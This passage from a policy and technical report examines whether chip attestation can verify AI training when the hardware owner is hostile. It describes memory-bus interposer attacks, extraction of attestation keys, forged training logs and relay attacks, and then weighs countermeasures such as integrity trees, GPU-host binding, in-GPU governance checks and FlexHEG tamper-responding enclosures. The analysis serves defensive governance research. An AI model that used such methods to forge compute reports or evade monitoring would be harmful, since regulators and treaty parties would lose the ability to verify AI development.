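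According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed a bill under which people who expose illegal chip exports could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines and protection against retaliation. The bill would not cover a forged training log, but a regulator could offer similar rewards and protection to people who report one. Technicians would be less likely to report anything if the owner told them that the interposers were for testing memory. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and they warn that a state might suppress disclosures.

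Revoking copied keys helps only after someone discovers the copying. The verifier could instead order all 10,000 servers to be reset on a fixed schedule and reject their old identities. If the owner still has access to the servers after a reset, repeating the attack would take another 2,500 hours of work. Intel could revoke every certificate for the affected processors, but that would leave the verifier with no Intel attestations to check.

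Legal risk is a better deterrent, at least for a company under a domestic regulator. A company that misreports a training run can blame a mistake, but an interposer, 10,000 copied keys and months of forged quotes would be very hard to explain that way. Attestation is therefore of some use even when the owner can break it, because cheating requires deliberate fraud by several people. But the deterrent comes mainly from the courts and the chance of discovery, so a company that thinks discovery is unlikely may take the risk.

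These deterrents are much weaker when the owner is a state. A state can keep its technicians on a military base and will not prosecute them. The 2,500 hours would be a minor obstacle for a government prepared to break a treaty on AI. Discovery could still matter, because the other parties might abandon the treaty or resume their own training, but those parties would need evidence from outside the owner's servers.

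Cheap interposers matter for a treaty even though states could already break chips in a laboratory. Ansari argues that a state could probe or edit individual chips, but that doing so to thousands of them would be economically implausible. TEE.fail removes that obstacle on Intel hosts, because the owner does not have to cut into any chip and can attack 10,000 servers in a few days.

### What governance proposals assume about physical access

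Several writers on AI governance had recognised the problem before the attacks. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report on an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues proposed using chips to verify training, check location and enforce licences. They said this would need strong protection against physical attacks, potentially including attacks by states. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that owners would probably be able to circumvent chip-based verification until research had advanced considerably, and that states might have to replace insecure AI chips altogether.

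RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide that refers to August 2025 as recent, lists SGX, TDX and SEV among products that organisations can buy. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset security company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", although Intel's own engineers had ruled that out for scalable SGX in 2021.

No common view has emerged since the attacks. Ruiloba Portilla warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The *PAL*M* prototype excludes bus interposers, which is a normal way to limit a research project, but a regulator could not adopt the prototype with that exclusion.

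Ansari sorts hostile owners into three groups. He expects companies that want to evade reporting rules to rely mostly on flaws in software and firmware. He thinks physical attacks become realistic for well-funded groups outside government, and that states could take chips apart. This ranking was out of date when he published it in April 2026, because TEE.fail had made physical attacks on the host CPU feasible for any company that owns AI servers.

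Ansari's remedy is also a poor fit for these hosts. He argues that governance hardware need not be unbreakable, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. He compares this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites, and suggests that inspectors could cut open suspect chips. Recording the memory bus does not alter the processor, so inspectors would find nothing wrong with it.

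Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defends a lower standard. He proposes that chips keep signed records of large training runs and regularly report their compliance. He argues that such measures are useful if they make evasion more costly and complicated, just as "Door locks do not prevent all burglaries" but are still useful. By that test, attestation with a register of machines is worth having for a domestic regulator, because a dishonest company would need a large and incriminating project to evade it. The comparison with locks fails if the verifier accepts any valid quote, because a single extracted key could then be used to forge quotes for any number of machines.

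Gloria Z comes closest to the position that the experiments support. She is enthusiastic about TEEs and expects commercial demand for private AI services to improve them. But she counts physical attacks as part of the problem in a treaty, because the party under inspection holds the chips, and she calls key extraction through the memory bus "relatively low-hanging fruit". She also thinks the security problems are fixable, which may be true of future designs. But the owner of 10,000 existing servers can keep extracting keys from them for as long as the verifier accepts their attestation quotes.

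## Hardware and enclosures that could withstand the owner

Intel's and AMD's software fixes left the underlying hardware exposed, as KU Leuven noted after Battering RAM. A verifier who suspects the owner therefore needs either different hardware or a barrier between the owner and the hardware. The table compares five options that do not rely on an honest operator.

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost | Maturity |
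|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and a tree for host memory | Replay, aliasing and dictionaries of ciphertext | Watching addresses, opening the chip | About a quarter of the protected memory, and slower reads | Sold for small regions, research at server scale |
| Host memory inside the processor package | Interposers on the memory bus | Software flaws, opening the package | Less memory, harder repairs | Sold, but not for this purpose |
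| GPU and host sign each other's identity | Relayed GPU reports | Hosts with stolen keys | Small if hardware encrypts the link | Standards exist, deployment is partial |
| Governance check inside the GPU | Forged host quotes | Attacks on the GPU itself | Under 1 per cent of the chip, in one estimate | Proposal |
| Sealed enclosure with its own monitoring processor | Undetected access to whatever is inside | Attackers who can defeat the enclosure | $10 million to $100 million to develop | Early prototype |

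### Counters and a tree for a whole server

Classic SGX had the most complete protection against a hostile owner, but that protection slowed memory reads and writes. Intel gave it up to protect more memory with less delay.

Suppose a line of data has version number 7. The version is stored on the DIMM in a line of versions, and that line has a counter of its own one level up, currently 12. The line holding this second counter is also on the DIMM. Its counter is 30 and sits inside the processor. To write new data, the processor:

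1. raises the version to 8, encrypts the data with it, and computes a new tag for the data;
2. raises the counter above to 13, because the line of versions has changed, and uses 13 to compute that line's new tag;
3. raises the internal counter to 31, because the line holding the 13 has changed too, and uses 31 to compute its tag.

To read the data back, the processor starts with the number it can trust, 31, and uses it to check the line holding the 13. It then uses 13 to check the line of versions, and version 8 to check and decrypt the data. If any check fails, the machine stops.

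Now suppose the owner copied everything on the DIMM before the write and puts it all back afterwards:

| Number | Before the write | After the write | After the owner's replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, on the DIMM | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Counter above it, on the DIMM | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Top counter, in the processor | 30 | 31 | 31 |

The processor computed the tag on the restored line, which holds the 12, with version 30. It checks the line with version 31, so the tags do not match. An alias would not help the owner either, because it gives access only to the DIMM. The changing version also stops WireTap and TEE.fail, because an entry in the signing table would produce a new ciphertext each time and the owner could not build a dictionary.

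An attacker can still read the addresses on the bus, which Lee and colleagues used against classic SGX in 2019. The kind of constant-time code that failed against TEE.fail does protect a signing key from an attacker who sees only addresses.

As Intel found, the tree is hard to scale. *SecScale* (2024) likewise attributes the delay to the tree's growing depth, and in *Toleo*, Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024) write that existing trees protect only a few megabytes because the extra memory accesses grow "prohibitively". If Gueron's layout were extended to a server with 4 terabytes of memory, about 1 terabyte would hold tags and counters instead of data, and in the worst case the processor would fetch eleven lines to read one.

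Most reads would have less overhead than that. The processor can stop checking counters when it reaches one that it has already checked and still holds in its cache, and one line of versions covers eight neighbouring lines of data. A program that reads data in order would therefore slow down much less than one that reads from scattered addresses. Gueron's measurements are a poor guide to either case on a large server, because they covered only a small protected region.

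Another option is to keep the version numbers outside ordinary DIMMs. Dong and colleagues propose a "smart memory" device with its own trusted logic, connected through CXL. If the device can protect the version numbers itself, the processor no longer needs a tree to check them. But the owner could then attack the device or its link to the processor, so the link would need encryption and replay protection, and the device would have to withstand someone who opens it.

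A processor designer could also build a small tree that covers only the most sensitive software. Intel's attestation enclaves would fit in a region the size of the old one, and the tree would protect the PCK from a bus attack. The training log is harder to protect this way. The logging program could run in the small region, but the operating system and training software around it would still run in memory that the owner could replay.

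### Memory inside the package

If the host's working memory were inside the processor package, the owner would have no bus to fit an interposer on. GPUs already keep their memory in the package, which makes it much harder to probe.

Intel has sold a server processor, the Xeon Max, that has 64 GB of memory in its package and can run without DIMMs. Gu and colleagues gave each of their test virtual machines 64 GB to manage one H100, so 64 GB is enough for at least some work. A full training server needs more. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of a B200 at 183 GB, which comes to nearly 1.5 terabytes for eight GPUs. A host with two Xeon Max processors would have 128 GB and would have to pass models and data through that memory in small pieces. When memory failed, the owner would have to replace a processor instead of a DIMM.

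The attestation would have to show that the protected software used only the in-package memory. Otherwise the owner could add DIMMs and move the software onto them.

Protecting only the attestation key would take far less space, since the key and the calculations that use it need a few kilobytes. But AMD's Secure Processor already keeps its key separate, and BadRAM still produced false reports and TEE.fail extracted a secret from a virtual machine. Protecting the key alone would make forgery harder, but it would not make the host trustworthy.

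### Grace, Vera and Vera Rubin

Nvidia could in principle build any of these protections into its own host CPUs, because it designs both the CPU and the GPU, but its Grace CPU did not serve as a protected host. A Grace Blackwell board joins one Grace CPU to two GPUs, and an NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs on such boards. Petrie and Aarne (2025) noted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia's early-access confidential computing worked with AMD and Intel hosts but not yet with Grace. Nvidia's published requirement for TDX or SEV also excluded Grace. A verifier could still verify the identity of the GPUs in such a rack, but would have no protected virtual machine to report what they were training. Grace's memory chips are soldered to the board, which makes an interposer harder to fit than on a DIMM, but the wiring is still outside the processor package.

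Vera, the successor to Grace, is part of the rack that Nvidia presents as a single TEE. A stolen Intel PCK would presumably be useless there, because the rack has no Intel host to impersonate. But the memory bus is still exposed, because Vera's LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory, sits on removable modules called SOCAMMs. The interposers from Battering RAM and TEE.fail would not fit these modules, so an owner would have to build a new one for a different connector and different signals.

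Whether a new interposer would succeed depends on how the memory is encrypted. Vera is an Arm processor, and Arm's standard architecture for confidential virtual machines does not itself provide memory integrity or freshness, so Nvidia would have to add them. Before relying on a Vera Rubin rack, a verifier should find out whether writing the same data to the same address produces a new ciphertext each time, whether the processor can detect old data, and whether software that keeps data in the memory modules ever uses the attestation key. The label "TEE" does not guarantee any of these protections, since Intel also applies it to TDX.

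### Binding the GPU to its host

The relay in the dstack test worked because neither chip's report identified the other chip. Existing industry standards provide most of what a fix would need. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, lets two devices authenticate each other and agree on keys. TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, lets a confidential virtual machine check a device, lock its settings and then give it access to private memory. A third standard encrypts the PCIe link in hardware and detects altered or replayed messages.

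Nvidia already uses SPDM for the session between the driver and the GPU, but apparently only the host authenticates the other side. TDISP likewise mainly lets the virtual machine decide whether to trust the device. The verifier needs the host and the GPU to authenticate each other, and the result to appear in both signed reports.

Let *t* be a hash of all the messages in one handshake. The two ends compute the same *t*, and any other session gives a different one. The host proves its identity to the GPU by signing *t*. If *H* and *G* are the identities of the host and the GPU, *k* and *g* their secret keys, *m* the measurement of the host's software and *c* the verifier's challenge, the verifier receives

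Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *t* ‖ *G* ‖ *c*) from the host, and Sign(*g*, *t* ‖ *H* ‖ *c*) from the GPU.

It accepts them only if the values of *t* match and each report names the chip that signed the other.

If the owner tries the dstack relay again with genuine, unstolen keys, the report from the GPU in the second computer will contain the wrong *t* and *H*, because that GPU has a session with the second computer's host. The owner could instead forward the handshake itself, so that the approved host and the distant GPU connect to each other. But then those two chips, both protected, share keys that the owner does not have, and the owner's network only carries traffic between them.

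A stolen host key defeats this arrangement. The owner runs ordinary software that holds *k*, opens a session with any genuine GPU and signs *t*. The GPU correctly reports that its partner proved it was *H*. Link encryption does not help, because it protects against someone tapping the wire, and the owner now controls one end of the link. The owner can use a GPU in another building for the handshake and train on different GPUs, so the relay works again. On AMD's Milan processors, the software-only attack by Shen and Qin would give the owner the necessary key without an interposer.

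Binding is still worth having because it prevents the relay attack on every host whose keys are safe, and it may also make the server faster. At present the host encrypts PCIe traffic in software. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reached about 10 GB per second for each GPU and used only one CPU core, however many threads they added. Each batch of work that the host submitted to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and about 31 microseconds longer on an eight-GPU system. Encryption in the link hardware would remove the bandwidth bottleneck, though not necessarily the delay for each batch. Gu and colleagues could not test this newer arrangement because it was unavailable on their platform.

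### A governance check inside the GPU

If the verifier cannot trust the host, the GPU could keep the record itself. Its firmware would count the operations the GPU performs, or hash the programs and data it receives, and include the result in the GPU's signed report. Even if the owner forged TDX quotes, the GPU's record would not change.

GPUs already have many of the parts needed. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. One of them, the GPU System Processor, has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A separate security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before starting it. According to Gu and colleagues, another security processor, SEC2, is the only part of the GPU that can read the identity key in the fuses. Ansari points out that the H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations,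 memory accesses, traffic and power use, but its designers meant them for debugging. Software can reach them through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a check on a hostile owner.

A stronger version would build the check into the chip's circuits. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for small security blocks, each holding a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. To remove the limit, an owner would have to disable thousands of blocks spread across the chip.

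Counting operations across many GPUs can count some of them twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although the two chips did only 3,000. To avoid this, each GPU's log has to record which chip did which operations.

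A verifier also can't tell from a count what the GPU was used for. To show that a GPU trained only the declared model, the firmware would have to record enough about the program and data for the verifier to compare them with the declaration. Recording that much conflicts with confidentiality. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers in confidential mode to stop them leaking information about the work. A governance log would therefore have to be less detailed than a profiler's, or stay inside the GPU until the firmware had reduced it to a simple result.

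The owner could attack the GPU instead of the host. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common way to get past a firmware check, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it verifies the signature. Designers can defend against this by repeating the check and comparing the results. The whole record would rely on the GPU's key, so it matters a great deal how well current GPUs resist this attack.

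Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its GPUs. This is convenient for a US regulator, but a treaty would require a rival state to trust proprietary code from an American company. Ansari cites an estimate that changes to the chip itself would take the leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips had the feature.

### A guarantee processor in a locked box

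*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a design meant to avoid trusting either the host or the GPU's manufacturer. It combines a small, openly designed chip, called the guarantee processor, with an enclosure that protects that chip and the GPU from tampering. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the report.

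In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor. They suggest building it into the network card, which owners can replace without redesigning the GPU. The software running the job would report each operation as it happened. The guarantee processor would then read parts of the GPU's memory, repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Afterwards it could sign a statement such as "this model used less than the permitted amount of computation" without revealing the model.

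The guarantee processor can check a small sample of operations. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU. If it repeats a random 1 in 192 operations and the owner's log contains 1,000 false entries, the chance that it misses them all is (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the guarantee processor reads the GPU's real memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might feed it false readings, because the data reaches it over PCIe through several other components. Nvidia's confidential mode also currently blocks outside devices from reading GPU memory. GPUs inside one server or NVL72 rack exchange most of their data over NVLink, which does not pass through the network card. An owner could therefore run an undeclared job on 72 GPUs with little traffic for the card to inspect, so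 detecting it would depend on the memory readings.

Ansari adds that a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. An owner who defeats it controls everything it was supposed to check, but would have to defeat security blocks spread across a chip one by one. He also notes that nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow the GPU's traffic.

### How an enclosure detects the owner

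An enclosure could help protect ordinary servers too. If a verifier sealed the host CPU, its DIMMs and the GPUs in one box before the owner could copy any keys, the owner would have to break open the box to fit an interposer. An enclosure around the GPU alone would leave the host's memory bus as exposed as it is now.

Tampering with a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark that inspectors can find later, which is useful against an owner who would cheat only in secret. Petrie and Aarne think that seals and cameras from nuclear inspections would be fairly simple to adapt, although some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated.

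Checking seals works better than a plain inspection, which had about an 18 per cent chance of success in the earlier example, because the evidence lasts. If the owner has broken into 100 of 10,000 sealed servers at any time since the last visit, an inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding a broken seal, and checking 300 raises this to about 95 per cent. Even if inspectors recognised only half of the broken seals, the chance with 300 servers would be about 78 per cent. But an owner who needs to open only one server, for instance to read a secret that many servers share, would still probably escape detection.

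The walls of a tamper-responding enclosure contain a fine wire mesh, and a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling or cutting changes those properties, which triggers the circuit to erase the secret keys within milliseconds. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. The sensors need a battery because an owner could otherwise switch off the power before cutting.

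Some designs derive the secret key from the enclosure's wall. Tiny differences in the mesh make every enclosure unique, and a chip measures them and converts the measurements into a key, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Cutting the wall destroys the information needed to produce the key, and the design needs no battery. However, producing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks, and the key passes through ordinary circuits whenever the chip uses it.

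Erasing keys stops the owner from signing false reports but leaves a working GPU. A treaty that limits future training may need more than key erasure, since a state could break it openly. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that would burn out parts of the chip, microscopic links that would permanently disable it, and a small charge of heat-producing material on the chip's surface.

Companies already sell enclosures of this kind for much smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Neither manufacturer publishes much about how its protection works, so the products are hard for a suspicious state to evaluate.

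### What FlexHEG's authors have not shown

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) expresses confidence that some version of the proposal is feasible, but says the level of security it could achieve is unknown. The paper describes a prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, and says the prototype is not meant to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues still expected that early versions might have to compromise on security.

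Petrie and Aarne also write that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. That cost is crucial for a treaty. If a specialist laboratory needs a week to break one enclosure, a state could steal one secret but would struggle to open 10,000 servers unnoticed. If technicians could repeat a laboratory's method in 15 minutes, the enclosure would offer little more protection than today's hosts do.

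Heat makes a secure enclosure harder to build for a GPU than for a bank's key store. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving a route for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam for air cooling, or a sealed liquid loop that releases its heat at the wall. A larger enclosure, around a tray or a whole rack, is easier to design and fit. But one break-in then exposes more GPUs, and one failed part can force the owner to open the box.

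Such failures are common. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate per GPU, a fleet of 80,000 would have about 43 interruptions a day. If one in ten required a technician to open an enclosure, the verifier would have to supervise about four repairs a day. The owner could reduce the number of openings by installing spare GPUs inside each enclosure and leaving broken ones in place, but would have to buy hardware that sits idle.

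The authors estimate that a serious development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre. They have no firm figure for the added cost per GPU, but they roughly guess that owners would tolerate an increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong political support.

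Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished building their planned data centres. Devices added to existing servers could take 2 to 4 years if they proved easy to integrate. For protection built into new GPUs, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034.

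### Who controls the guarantee processor

Whoever controls a device that can stop a GPU from working could also use it for their own ends. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments monitor citizens and expose companies' trade secrets. A state might also hide a flaw in the design to evade its own obligations or sabotage another country's chips.

FlexHEG proposes publishing the whole design so that each party could inspect it and compare randomly chosen chips with the plans. The owner would see everything the device sent out. The circuit that destroys a GPU after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

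New rules would need signatures from several parties. Suppose five states each hold a key and the guarantee processor accepts an update only with four signatures. No state could impose a rule alone, but any two could block one, including an urgent security fix. The authors also consider a permanent set of minimal rules that an owner could always return to, such as a limit on how many GPUs may work together. This would protect owners from increasingly strict updates. But if the permanent version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.
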